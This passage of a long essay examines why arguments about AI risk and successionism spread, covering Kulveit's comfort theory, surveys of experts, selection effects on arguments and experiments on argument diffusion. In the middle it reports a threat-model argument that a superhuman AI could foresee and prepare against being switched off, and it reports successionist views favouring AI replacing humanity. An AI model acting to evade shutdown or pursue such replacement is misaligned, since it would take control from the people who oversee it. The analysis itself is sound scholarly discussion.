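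Baum starts from the sadness about obsolescence that Kulveit describes but draws a different conclusion, suggesting that some people cope by deciding that the machines will never be that good, and others by deciding that the machines deserve to win. Yampolskiy includes the second response in his list of objections as "Let the Smarter Beings Win". He also lists an argument based purely on comfort, which Alan Turing called "Heads in the Sand" in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. It says that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting.

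Two of the causes Yampolskiy gives for AI risk skepticism have little to do with comfort. One is unfamiliarity, as he thinks many critics have never read the literature, or have seen only weak versions of the argument and reasonably rejected them. The other is conflict of interest, which can lead an executive to tell reporters that his product is safe while privately doubting it.

His standard is too generous to his own side. He writes that it is difficult for a sharp mind to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who studies it and remains unconvinced then looks dull or biased, so no one can count as a counterexample to his theory. This leaves little room for cases like Katja Grace's list of gaps.

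### Reasons and rationalisations

Successionists would answer that they reached their view by thinking about value. In the discussion under Kulveit's essay, one reader tentatively defended them on these grounds, arguing that beliefs are worth having when a reliable process produces them, and that if tension relief can explain away any belief, it will undermine almost all of them. Most people who become successionists have reasoned about consciousness, agency and the long-run future, and that reasoning explains much of why they hold the view. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also complained that one could write a very similar essay about AI safety.

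Kulveit replied that he did not think most ideas spread by relieving tension. People learn to stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, build things or coordinate with strangers, so its spread needs another explanation, and he doubted that the explanation was good reasoning. Questions about what morality is, what has value and where the far future will go are so hard that anybody can find "profound sounding" reasons for almost any position, so people without philosophical training will tend to settle on a theory of value that fits what they already wanted to believe. He added that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and guessed that rigorous thought accounts for only a small part of its spread.

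Kulveit's point about hard questions is a good one, but it also applies to his own reasons. One of his arguments for keeping humanity is that the things people value about it may be too subtle to put into explicit arguments, and a successionist could call that profound-sounding too. The difficulty of the subject does favour Kulveit in one respect, because replacing humanity could not be undone, and somebody who is unsure what matters should be slow to destroy things permanently. This reason for caution holds whether or not successionists are rationalising. Kulveit's remark about philosophers would be stronger evidence, but he gives no survey or count to support it.

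Some successionist arguments depend more on facts than on deep theories of value. Another reader argued that if there are many easy ways to destroy civilisation, humans will find one before long, with or without AI. Stopping AI would then leave no intelligence in the solar system, whereas a powerful AI would probably at least protect itself and might protect people. The reader mentioned not working in AI to show that the temptation Kulveit describes did not apply. One can dispute each step of the argument, for instance by asking whether defences would improve as quickly as the means of destruction.

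Whatever Faggella's motives, his argument about the flame depends on AI systems being conscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. If they were not, handing them the world would put the flame out. Kulveit also observes that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the kind people will get by default is good.

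Arguments against AI risk deserve the same treatment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write out three objections common in the press as premises and a conclusion, and ask whether each argument works.

One argument for dismissing AI extinction risk is that talk of it distracts from present harms, such as biased systems and misinformation, and lets technology companies set the agenda. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. In 2024 the governor of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They grant there may be some trade-offs, since a project to clean biased training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

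Another objection is that any AI disaster would require human carelessness or malice, so it's enough to work on those. They reply that this is true but useless if every accident counts as human failure, and that finding out which failures matter may require studying takeovers. The last objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine, if only by switching it off. They argue that a machine far cleverer than its makers could foresee that and prepare for it, and that before it exists people may fail to recognise the danger or to agree on stopping.

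They conclude that none of the three is a compelling reason to give extinction less attention. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He therefore has a stake in the conclusion, but readers can still check the reasoning.

Comfort would explain the spread of some of these objections much better than others. The off-switch objection is reassuring because it leaves people in charge. But the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who makes the distraction argument, accuses people of warning about extinction while investing heavily in AI companies. An engineer at one of those companies would feel worse if he came to agree with her. Her version includes none of the three things on Kulveit's list, so comfort would be a poor explanation if her argument has spread among such engineers.

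### Feared technologies that turned out fine

A very common argument for dismissing AI risk is that people have always feared new technologies and have usually overestimated their dangers, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. Andreessen uses the example of fire, which can burn down cities but also kept early humans warm and safe. In a public debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun cited Socrates' belief that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

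The standard objection is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that passed some filter as if they were all the cases. Every technology on these lists turned out well. The lists leave out airships, which some people rightly thought were a dangerous way to carry passengers, as well as food additives that proved to cause cancer and pesticides that poisoned people and land.

To illustrate the filter's effect with invented numbers, suppose people have raised serious alarms about 100 technologies, and 80 of the alarms were false. A speaker lists ten famous false alarms. If only 20 had been false, the speaker could still have listed the same ten, so the audience can't tell from the list whether 80 or 20 of the alarms were false.

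The objection therefore works against the list, but it doesn't refute the premise that people usually overestimate the dangers, or show that AI is dangerous. Somebody could go through old newspapers, record every serious alarm about a new technology, and count how many were justified. If 80 out of 100 were false, that would be some reason to expect the next one to be false too. This reasoning doesn't assume in advance that AI is safe, so critics who say that the argument simply begs the question go too far. People who warn about AI can also choose examples selectively, by listing only technologies that proved dangerous, such as airships and pesticides.

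Even an honest count of past warnings would have limits. Some technologies turned out well because people believed the warnings and added brakes, inspections or laws, which can make those warnings look foolish afterwards. A 20% chance of being right would also be alarming if the warning was that everyone would die. And if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case from history is weak evidence about how likely one is. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, collects remarks he expects researchers to regret, and Yampolskiy reproduces one that makes this mistake: no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will.

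The list of past false alarms is probably popular partly because it reassures listeners that progress will go on as before and that worriers have always looked silly. False alarms are also more fun to repeat than correct ones. LeCun recommended a website that collects old newspaper clippings with absurd predictions about new inventions, and a correct warning about a poisonous pesticide would not be funny enough to include. The argument may also spread for the better reason that many of the old alarms were exaggerated.

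### What would test the comfort theory

Kulveit offers a mechanism and a set of quotations but no measurements. A survey could check one of his claims, that the tension grows stronger the closer people are to the arrival of human-level AI and the closer their social ties to those developing it. If he is right, comforting views should be more common inside the industry than outside it, and should become more common as the technology improves.

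AI practitioners view AI more favourably than the public does. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The Pew Research Center had found a wider gap in 2025, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public favourable. The gap fits the theory that comforting arguments spread, but it may also exist because people who like AI choose to work on it. People can also view AI favourably and still think it very dangerous.

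Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts more directly. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 for people in industry, 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. The gap between industry and academia is in the direction Kulveit would predict. But fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.3.

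Other answers went the opposite way, with industry respondents less inclined than academics to think that human-level AI is too far off to worry about, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, or that safety work wastes time. Only about one in ten people replied to Field's invitation, and working in industry is a rough measure of closeness to the companies building the most advanced systems.

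Field's main finding suggests another explanation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety, and a third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Experts who have never met the argument for AI risk have no tension to relieve. Kulveit assumes that most people who build AI know the basic argument, and perhaps they do, even without the vocabulary. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject unpleasant may avoid reading about it, and people who found the first argument weak may have stopped there, as in the drop-out effect. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities.

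A better test would survey the same people over several years, before and after they join an AI company. If comfort shapes belief, their views should become more reassuring after they join. The change should be largest among those who already accepted the argument for AI risk, because they have the most tension to relieve. If their views stay the same, the difference between insiders and outsiders comes from who applies. The study would also have to follow people who leave, because resigning is another way to end the discomfort. If worried employees resign, comforting beliefs will become more common among those who remain, even if nobody changes their mind.

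One of Kulveit's readers doubted that successionists had ever been afraid or sad about AI, and thought they had just assumed that progress is good. Researchers could ask successionists how they felt before they adopted the view, but the answers would be hard to interpret, because people who were comforted by it may no longer remember being upset.

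## Whether an argument's history matters if you can judge the argument

Many people would say it doesn't matter whether successionists were ever upset, or whether people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they know a secret. Someone who can check an argument's premises and conclusion doesn't need to know why it appealed to anybody else.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* applies this principle to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that superhuman AI would end life on Earth. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. The reviewer grants that there is a lot to say about Yudkowsky as a person and about the politics of the AI industry, but thinks none of it is worth anyone's time if the book may be right. The reviewer keeps returning to the question "Who is right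 on the merits?"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer noticed that the book also relies on two claims it barely defends: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. In the reviewer's view, most intelligent critics expect companies to build a much better ChatGPT, and the book gives them little reason to think otherwise. The reviewer found this gap by examining the argument, and could not have found it by studying Yudkowsky's personality.

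Richard Ngo likewise thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He was responding to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, where Kulveit explains a view by the relief it brings. Ngo would have preferred three posts: a neutral one on how sets of ideas spread, a second refuting successionism, and a third explaining its appeal. Kulveit's version reminded him of a course on cognitive biases that keeps using Republicans as its example. Since one could write much the same essay about AI safety, Ngo suggested seeing Kulveit's essay as a "new weapon" that the AI safety memeplex had developed against its enemy. He admitted that he had once done something similar in a political post and had become reluctant to send it to people who didn't share his politics.

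Kulveit partly agreed. He accepted that he could have used several examples, but said that readers miss the point when he explains the process without one. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. This supports Ngo more than Kulveit, because if the explanation weakens true and false ideologies alike, losing confidence after hearing it is no evidence that the ideology was false. Another reader had reduced Kulveit's counterarguments to slogans such as "AI Now is too soon", and felt bad about it after seeing Ngo's comment.

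Ngo's symmetry objection shows that the mere availability of such an explanation can't decide between the two sides. One explanation may still be truer than the other, and evidence can show which, just as a detective can find out which of two heirs with a motive for murder was in the house.

### What it takes for merits to screen off history

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives a precise version of the case for judging arguments on their merits. One piece of evidence screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant. In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night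 affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

He thinks expert opinion works in much the same way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see them come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but somebody who already has the arguments learns little more from it:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

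Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make an odd claim about rocks. If they give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist's claim is at most slightly more credible. Similarly, how popular an argument is, and why, would be irrelevant to someone who fully understood it.

Yudkowsky limited this to hearers who know enough to follow the argument, since to anyone else it is just impressive noise. He added that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence the argument omits, and that some steps depend on intuitions that may take thirty years to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson replied under the post that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally give authority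 too much weight when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations bear on the question that a layperson who tries to check them will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

In this respect, arguments about superhuman AI are more like arguments about global warming than arguments in algebra. They have several steps, most of which require judgement about machines that nobody has built. A reader can work through them and still misjudge how good they are.

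The same essay uses dice to show why this matters. Two dice land independently, but if somebody knows that they add up to seven, she can infer from a six on the first that the second shows a one. Similarly, how convincing an argument seems depends on both its soundness and how well years of retelling have fitted it to its audience. If she knows only that an argument seems very convincing, and then learns that it has been retold many times, she should lower her estimate of its soundness.

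In logic, the genetic fallacy is the mistake of attacking a belief by pointing to what caused it. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which would be a poor reason to believe in it. Yudkowsky argues in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) that chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Where the evidence is less clear, he thinks people need to consider where an idea came from. For example, people who can't analyse a chess position themselves trust the computer Deep Blue because they know how its program searches for moves. Hal Finney, a commenter, suggested the name "genetic heuristic" for the proper use of a belief's origins.

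Yudkowsky also advises people to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they already dislike. Someone who thinks AI risk is silly should be wary of enjoying Cegłowski's comparison with a cult, and someone who finds successionism repellent should be equally wary of Kulveit's essay.

Discounting an idea because of its source is hard if you don't remember the source. One commenter learned that a close friend was a compulsive liar and stopped giving any weight to what he said. But the commenter already remembered some of the friend's claims as facts, without remembering who had made them.

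### When a belief's cause should weaken it

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by explaining what caused it. The reader who defended successionists against Kulveit appealed to process reliabilism, which he described as an account of what makes a belief true. Philosophers usually treat it as an account of what makes a belief justified. If explanations like Kulveit's undermined almost every belief, as that reader feared, they would also undermine belief in Kulveit's own theory.

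But a cause discredits a belief only if it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. A person believes there is a chair in the room because light from the chair reached her eyes, and she would not have believed it without the chair. Another of Kulveit's readers made a similar distinction, saying that relief can't explain all beliefs but may explain particular ones, where feeling better was at least as useful to our ancestors as understanding the world. The same reader admitted to having been convinced by about four examples and to having built a whole worldview on them too soon.

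In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since studying there was no reason to think it sound.

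In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova uses his case to ask when such a discovery should lower someone's confidence. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. Upbringing, schooling and evolution influence so many beliefs in this way that people who rejected all those beliefs would believe almost nothing. But some influences seem to discredit a belief.

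Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can ignore where it came from, and count it as luck that her upbringing led her to the truth. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore the most damning evidence that they had made a mistake. If a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. Likewise, a layman who thinks an extinct reptile was small and lithe should revise that view if he learns that the world's experts think it was big and heavy, even if he happens to be right.

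Another way out is permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes allow more than one rational conclusion. On this view Cohen would have been rational at Harvard too, so he has nothing to worry about. Vavova answers that a person can violate her own standards. Someone who cares about consistency may still form inconsistent beliefs through bias or wishful thinking, and learning that she has done so gives her reason to worry, however permissive rationality is. Her answer applies to Kulveit's claim because he accuses successionists of a kind of wishful thinking, not just of starting from different values.

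White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that a cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In his example, he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and that memory both sustains and justifies his belief. According to Vavova, White thinks an irrelevant influence casts doubt on a belief only through something else, such as the disagreement between Oxford and Harvard. She thinks the influence itself can be a problem, because it is sometimes evidence of error.

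Their disagreement makes little practical difference to someone weighing AI arguments. She would need to know whether what made an argument spread, such as dread or relief, would also have led her to accept it if it were unsound. Often she won't know, and she will have only weak evidence that she is wrong. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases, and argues that learning about the influence gives a person reason to investigate further but doesn't justify giving up the belief.

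### Why other people's agreement may add nothing

How much an argument's history should lower a reader's confidence depends on how much her mistakes overlap with those of the people who passed it on. Suppose 200 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and sound arguments convince her 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. She will accept 180 sound arguments and 80 unsound ones, so an argument that convinces her has a 69% chance (180 out of 260) of being sound.

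She then learns that an argument reaches her only if an earlier hearer found it convincing. If that hearer judges exactly as she does, he passed on the same 260 arguments, and all 260 convince her. Each still has a 69% chance of being sound, so the selection has done her no harm. But reading the arguments herself tells her nothing she couldn't have inferred from his passing them on.

She can count his judgement and her own as two separate checks only if her mistakes are independent of his, so that she catches nine out of ten of the unsound arguments that fooled him. Two such checks would cut the 200 sound arguments to 162 and the 800 unsound ones to 8, so about 95% of those left would be sound. If she shares his judgement half the time and judges independently the other half, the figure is about 80%. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from somebody who makes different mistakes.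 People who have stayed in a discussion through every step of a long argument, as in the drop-out effect, probably judge more alike than strangers do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they judged independently.

### Twenty wordings of the same argument

Each argument in that calculation had one chance to convince the reader, but in practice people try many versions. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, compare humanity's chances against a superintelligence to those of an army from the 1800s against a modern one. The reviewer at The Argument thinks the comparison holds up but prefers one in which humans are five-year-olds planning a cookie raid and the superintelligence is their mother. Both versions support the same claim, and parents will probably repeat the second.

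Suppose people put each argument into twenty wordings, and each wording of an unsound argument has an independent 10% chance of fooling the reader. Others who judge as she does discard the wordings that fail, so she sees one that works if there is one. The chance that none of the twenty would fool her is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so an unsound argument convinces her 88% of the time. A sound argument now convinces her almost always.

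| Wordings tried | Unsound arguments that convince her | Chance that a convincing argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% |

With twenty wordings, about 703 unsound arguments and 200 sound ones convince her, so an argument that convinces her has a 22% chance of being sound, compared with 20% before she read it. She judges any single wording as well as before, but the wordings she meets are no longer typical.

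Assuming that each wording has an independent chance of fooling her is pessimistic, because a reader who spots a flaw in one version will often spot it in the next. Suppose instead that half of the unsound arguments contain a flaw that no wording can hide from her, and that each wording of the others fools her 20% of the time. A single wording then gives the same 69% as before, but twenty wordings give 34% instead of 22%. She is still worse off than she would be with one plain version of each argument.

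In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes the limiting case, which the last row of the table almost reaches. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, the fact that an argument is convincing is no evidence either way, and the hearer should ignore it and keep her existing opinion. After his experience with crackpot histories, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology, and to nod politely and refuse to change his mind when offered a brilliant new theory.

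Alexander applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also sees that if everybody adopted it, nobody would discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, because only people who never learn to distrust arguments can do that. A law student who commented under the post gave an example that supports his caution. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, and the student considered the eugenicists' legal and scientific arguments very convincing. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether he saw a flaw in the arguments or was just unmoved by them.

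Alexander's rule depends on having a sensible opinion to start with, and people start with very different opinions about AI. Someone who thinks technology usually turns out well and someone who thinks powerful newcomers usually destroy the natives could both follow the rule for life without ever agreeing. The rule also requires each of them to ignore the other's rebuttals.

The reader does much better if her mistakes are unrelated to those of the people who chose the wording. Suppose they select from the same twenty wordings. The 703 unsound arguments that survive fooled them, but only about 70 also fool her. She accepts 180 of the 200 sound ones, so an argument that convinces her has a 72% chance of being sound, slightly higher than if she had met the arguments before anyone selected them.

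A reader can therefore ignore an argument's history only as far as her judgement resists whatever selection favoured. If retelling has made an argument frightening, but fear doesn't affect her judgement, she can ignore its history. She can also ignore the history of a mathematical proof that she checks line by line, because rewording can't make a false step valid. But if a vivid scenario persuaded earlier hearers, and vividness sways her too, she should treat her conviction as weak evidence that the argument is sound, however carefully she has thought about it.

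### When one side chooses what to send

People usually hear several arguments for a view at once, from someone who chose them. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that the owner of one of two boxes pays a clever arguer to persuade buyers that his box contains a diamond. The arguer states only true facts, such as that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, but he leaves out every fact that favours the other box. A buyer who gave each fact its usual weight would believe whatever the arguer had been paid to say.

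In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky explained how the buyer's belief should move instead. She starts at 50%, and her estimate rises with each point because it rules out that the arguer had fewer to make. When he says "Therefore" and stops, her estimate falls sharply, because he evidently had no more. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after he announces which box he favours. The buyer should then stay at almost exactly 50%, since the arguer didn't stop for lack of evidence. So if a newspaper article gives only three arguments against AI risk because the editor allowed 800 words, the shortness of the list means little, but the same list in a book-length attack would be a bad sign for the author's case.

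The right response to the same evidence can depend on how that evidence was selected. For example, a game show contestant looking for a prize picks one of three doors, and the host opens another, which has nothing behind it. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch to the remaining one. If he was always going to open that particular door, whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has picked the prize, she should stay.

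A weak argument can even count against its own conclusion, according to *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern labels unlikely. If people chose their arguments at random, any argument with some force should move a listener a little towards the conclusion. But listeners generally expect advocates to lead with their best argument. If that one is weak, the rest must be worse, and the listener should move away from the conclusion. Gwern was trying to show that the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct, might be rational. A 2017 replication, which he cites, failed to find the effect, so his model may be a better account of how people should respond to weak arguments than of how they do.

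A correspondent of Gwern's worked out an example in which arguments for a claim vary in quality, averaging 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. An advocate presents his four best, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all above both averages. If those four were all he had, they would be 2.3 times as likely to come from a true claim as from a false one, and a listener who started with 50% confidence in the claim should end with 70%. If he picked them from six, the ratio is 1.29 and she should end with 56%. If he picked them from ten, the ratio is 0.40 and she should end with 29%, because ten arguments for a true claim would probably have included something better.

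This matters when more people are looking for arguments on one side than on the other. With the same averages, if the supporters of a true claim have found ten arguments, their best one will score about 1.36 on average. The best argument for a false claim will average about 1.26 if its supporters have found ten, about 1.36 if they have found thirty, and about 1.45 if they have found a hundred. The false claim's supporters can therefore match the other side by finding three times as many arguments, if the audience compares only the best argument from each side.

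Nobody has counted how many people have searched for arguments on each side of the AI debate. Yudkowsky has made the case for danger for almost two decades, and the movement he helped to start includes people who work on the subject full time, whereas Cegłowski's rebuttal was a single talk by a software developer. But AI companies have billions of dollars that depend on AI seeming safe, and they can pay people to look for reassuring arguments. A lopsided search can mislead even when the searchers are honest. A commenter under *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a drug company whose scientists carefully prove that a pill doesn't cause one feared side effect but miss another because nobody thought about it.

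A reader who can't find out how hard each side has searched for arguments can look for some herself, on whichever side she has heard less from. In the correspondent's example, an argument that scores 1.3 is 2.1 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one if it is the first anyone found, but only 0.27 times as likely if it is the best of thirty. So a good objection that she thinks of in an afternoon should count for more than an equally good one that took a profession twenty years to find.

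## Whether true arguments spread better than false ones among people

The car argument and the twenty wordings used invented figures for how well people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure this, and their results seem to conflict. In experiments with logic puzzles, two or three people who had the right answer persuaded everyone else in the room. On Twitter, false stories reached more people than true ones.

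### Why truth might have an advantage

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think reasoning evolved for arguing. If it were instead a special human power for finding the truth, it would seem to work badly, because for about fifty years psychologists have given people tricky problems and found that most get them wrong. Brian Boyd (2018), who interviewed the pair about their book *The Enigma of Reason*, quotes its conclusion that "the idea of a failed superpower makes little sense". On their account, reasoning helps speakers find reasons that will convince other people and helps listeners judge whether those reasons are good enough. Listeners also compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Someone thinking alone will often defend a first guess, but a listener who disagrees will look for the flaw, so unsound arguments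 should be retold less often wherever people argue.

Percival (2012), in *The Myth of the Closed Mind*, goes further, claiming that almost nobody is immune to argument. People can refuse to read an argument, but they can't decide to be unmoved by a good one they have understood, any more than they can decide to believe the moon is made of cheese. He concludes that criticism can bring down even Communism or Islamic fundamentalism, though he grants that such movements can do a lot of damage first.

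Percival also thinks that protecting an ideology from criticism makes it harder to spread. For example, a sect that forbids its members to talk to outsiders shields them from doubt but gives up most of its chances to recruit. A preacher who makes a prophecy too vague to refute may also make it too vague to alarm anyone. Percival counts truth as an advantage in propaganda too. A false claim may embarrass the person who repeats it once somebody looks it up.

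Percival claims that people correct their errors once they become aware of them, and that much of the time they can't help becoming aware. This limits how closed an ideology can be, but it does much less to ensure that people's beliefs are true. The mother who shortened the manioc recipe had an open mind and would have gone back to the long version if she had known that the short one was harming her children, but she had no way to find out. Supporters of an idea don't need to shut out criticism that is this hard to verify.

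In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander calls reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, because logic done properly can only prove things that are true. He calls films, rhetoric and violence symmetric. For example, a health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If both hire good film-makers, he expects the films to be equally convincing, so which side wins is a matter of luck.

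Alexander claims this only for ideal conditions, which "may or may not ever happen in real life". At a minimum, he says, two people who disagree must both choose to talk, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, and keep to one subject, with no audience cheering them on. He thinks hardly anybody debated like this before the 2016 US election, and that people who call such debate useless have never tried it.

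His own evidence comes from an essay he wrote against voting for Donald Trump. Several Trump supporters called it the best case they had seen for the other side, though he doesn't think it converted anyone on the spot. In the same comments, two people who had leaned towards Hillary Clinton said that the arguments for Trump had brought them uncomfortably close to switching. So argument can move people who supposedly ignore it, but here it moved them in both directions. Researchers need a question with a known answer to find out whether argument moves people towards the truth.

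### Puzzles with a provable answer

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, used two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. In the second, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

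Earlier experiments had given puzzles like these to groups of about four people. A single member with the right answer usually convinced the others, even when they all disagreed with her and were more confident than she was. She can demonstrate the answer because it follows from things everyone in the group already accepts.

Claidière and colleagues tested whether people won over in this way could then convince others. They recruited 226 first-year students in Lyon, in twelve groups of 11 to 25. The students first worked on the puzzle alone for a few minutes, writing down an answer at intervals. Students in six of the groups then discussed it with their neighbours and tried to reach agreement, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

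The share of right answers rose sharply on both puzzles in the discussion groups, but in the silent groups it rose no faster than when people worked alone. The right answer won in one group where 2 of 14 students had started with it, and in another where 3 of 24 had. People with wrong answers most often rated their confidence ten out of ten.

In one group, nobody had solved the puzzle before the discussion, and every member's answer was wrong at the end. Discussion spread the right answer where somebody already had it, but it did not produce one.

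A second experiment tested whether a good argument stays convincing as people retell it. The 423 participants, recruited online, formed four chains of eight generations. Each person answered the Linda puzzle, read an argument for the right answer by somebody in the previous generation, and then wrote an argument for whatever they now believed. The arguments of later generations convinced about as many people as those of earlier generations. When the psychologist Frederic Bartlett passed arguments down a chain in 1932, they lost nearly all their content within a few links. But his participants had to memorise a fairly long passage that meant little to them, while the participants in this experiment had to persuade someone.

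They managed it by rebuilding the argument. In a further test with 295 people, half read an incomplete argument, such as the bare claim that Linda's marital status made no difference. It convinced 22% of those who had started with the usual wrong answer, compared with 50% for a complete argument. But 18 of the 26 people convinced by the incomplete argument wrote out a complete one, adding the missing steps. This is transformation, as in the story of the car, but here it added what was missing. The dinner guest's listeners couldn't tell that he had dropped a condition that mattered, whereas anyone who understood why the answer to the Linda puzzle is yes could work out what the argument lacked.

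The experimenters made it easier for good arguments to last by putting only complete, correct ones into the chains. The result shows that they can last, but not that they would beat bad ones if people chose freely which to repeat. Only about a third of the readers who started with the wrong answer both changed their minds and could explain why.

Claidière and colleagues also modelled a population in which 10% of each generation solve the puzzle unaided and the rest read arguments from the generation before. If each person reads one argument, the right answer reaches half the population only if about nine in ten people who read a correct argument understand it well enough to pass it on. If each person reads three or more, one in two people is enough.

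With the experiment's figure of one in three, their model predicts less success for the right answer. It settles at about 14% if people read one argument each. However many they read, it can't pass 40%, which is the 10% who find it alone plus a third of the other 90%. An answer that anybody can prove in two sentences could therefore stay a minority view among people who only read about it. The students in Lyon presumably did better because they could say what they hadn't understood and hear it explained again.

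### Accepting an answer on trust

The same researchers compared argument with two other things that might spread a true belief, the number of people who hold it and the authority of whoever states it. The table covers the Linda puzzle in three of their experiments and includes only people who first gave the usual wrong answer.

| What people saw | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
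| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| The same, plus an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 5 of 50 gave the right answer, plus an argument for each | 47% |
| The experimenters said which answer was right | 39% |
| The same, plus a complete argument | 78% |
| An incomplete argument from one earlier participant | 22% |
| A complete argument from one earlier participant | 50% |

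Large majorities had no effect on their own, and the gap between 62% and 47% could be due to chance. The experimenters' word persuaded many people, but the effect did not spread beyond them. Of the 22 who accepted the answer without any argument, 7 could explain it, and none gave the experimenters' word as a reason. The researchers then showed new people some of these converts' faulty explanations. Of the 35 who began with the wrong answer, one ended up with the right answer and a correct reason for it.

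*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier and colleagues, 2019) used a perceptual task with participants in the United States and Japan. Most participants who saw that an expert was reliable adopted the expert's answer, but only a minority mentioned the expertise when they tried to pass the answer on. In a second experiment, participants only read about the expert's competence, and fewer adopted the expert's answer.

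A true claim that people can only accept on trust becomes less convincing when repeated secondhand, because the reason for trusting it is lost. Claims that the audience can verify spread much better. Mathematicians quickly accepted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem because they could read the proof, even though the theorem refuted beliefs on which some of the most eminent of them had staked their careers.

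### False news on Twitter

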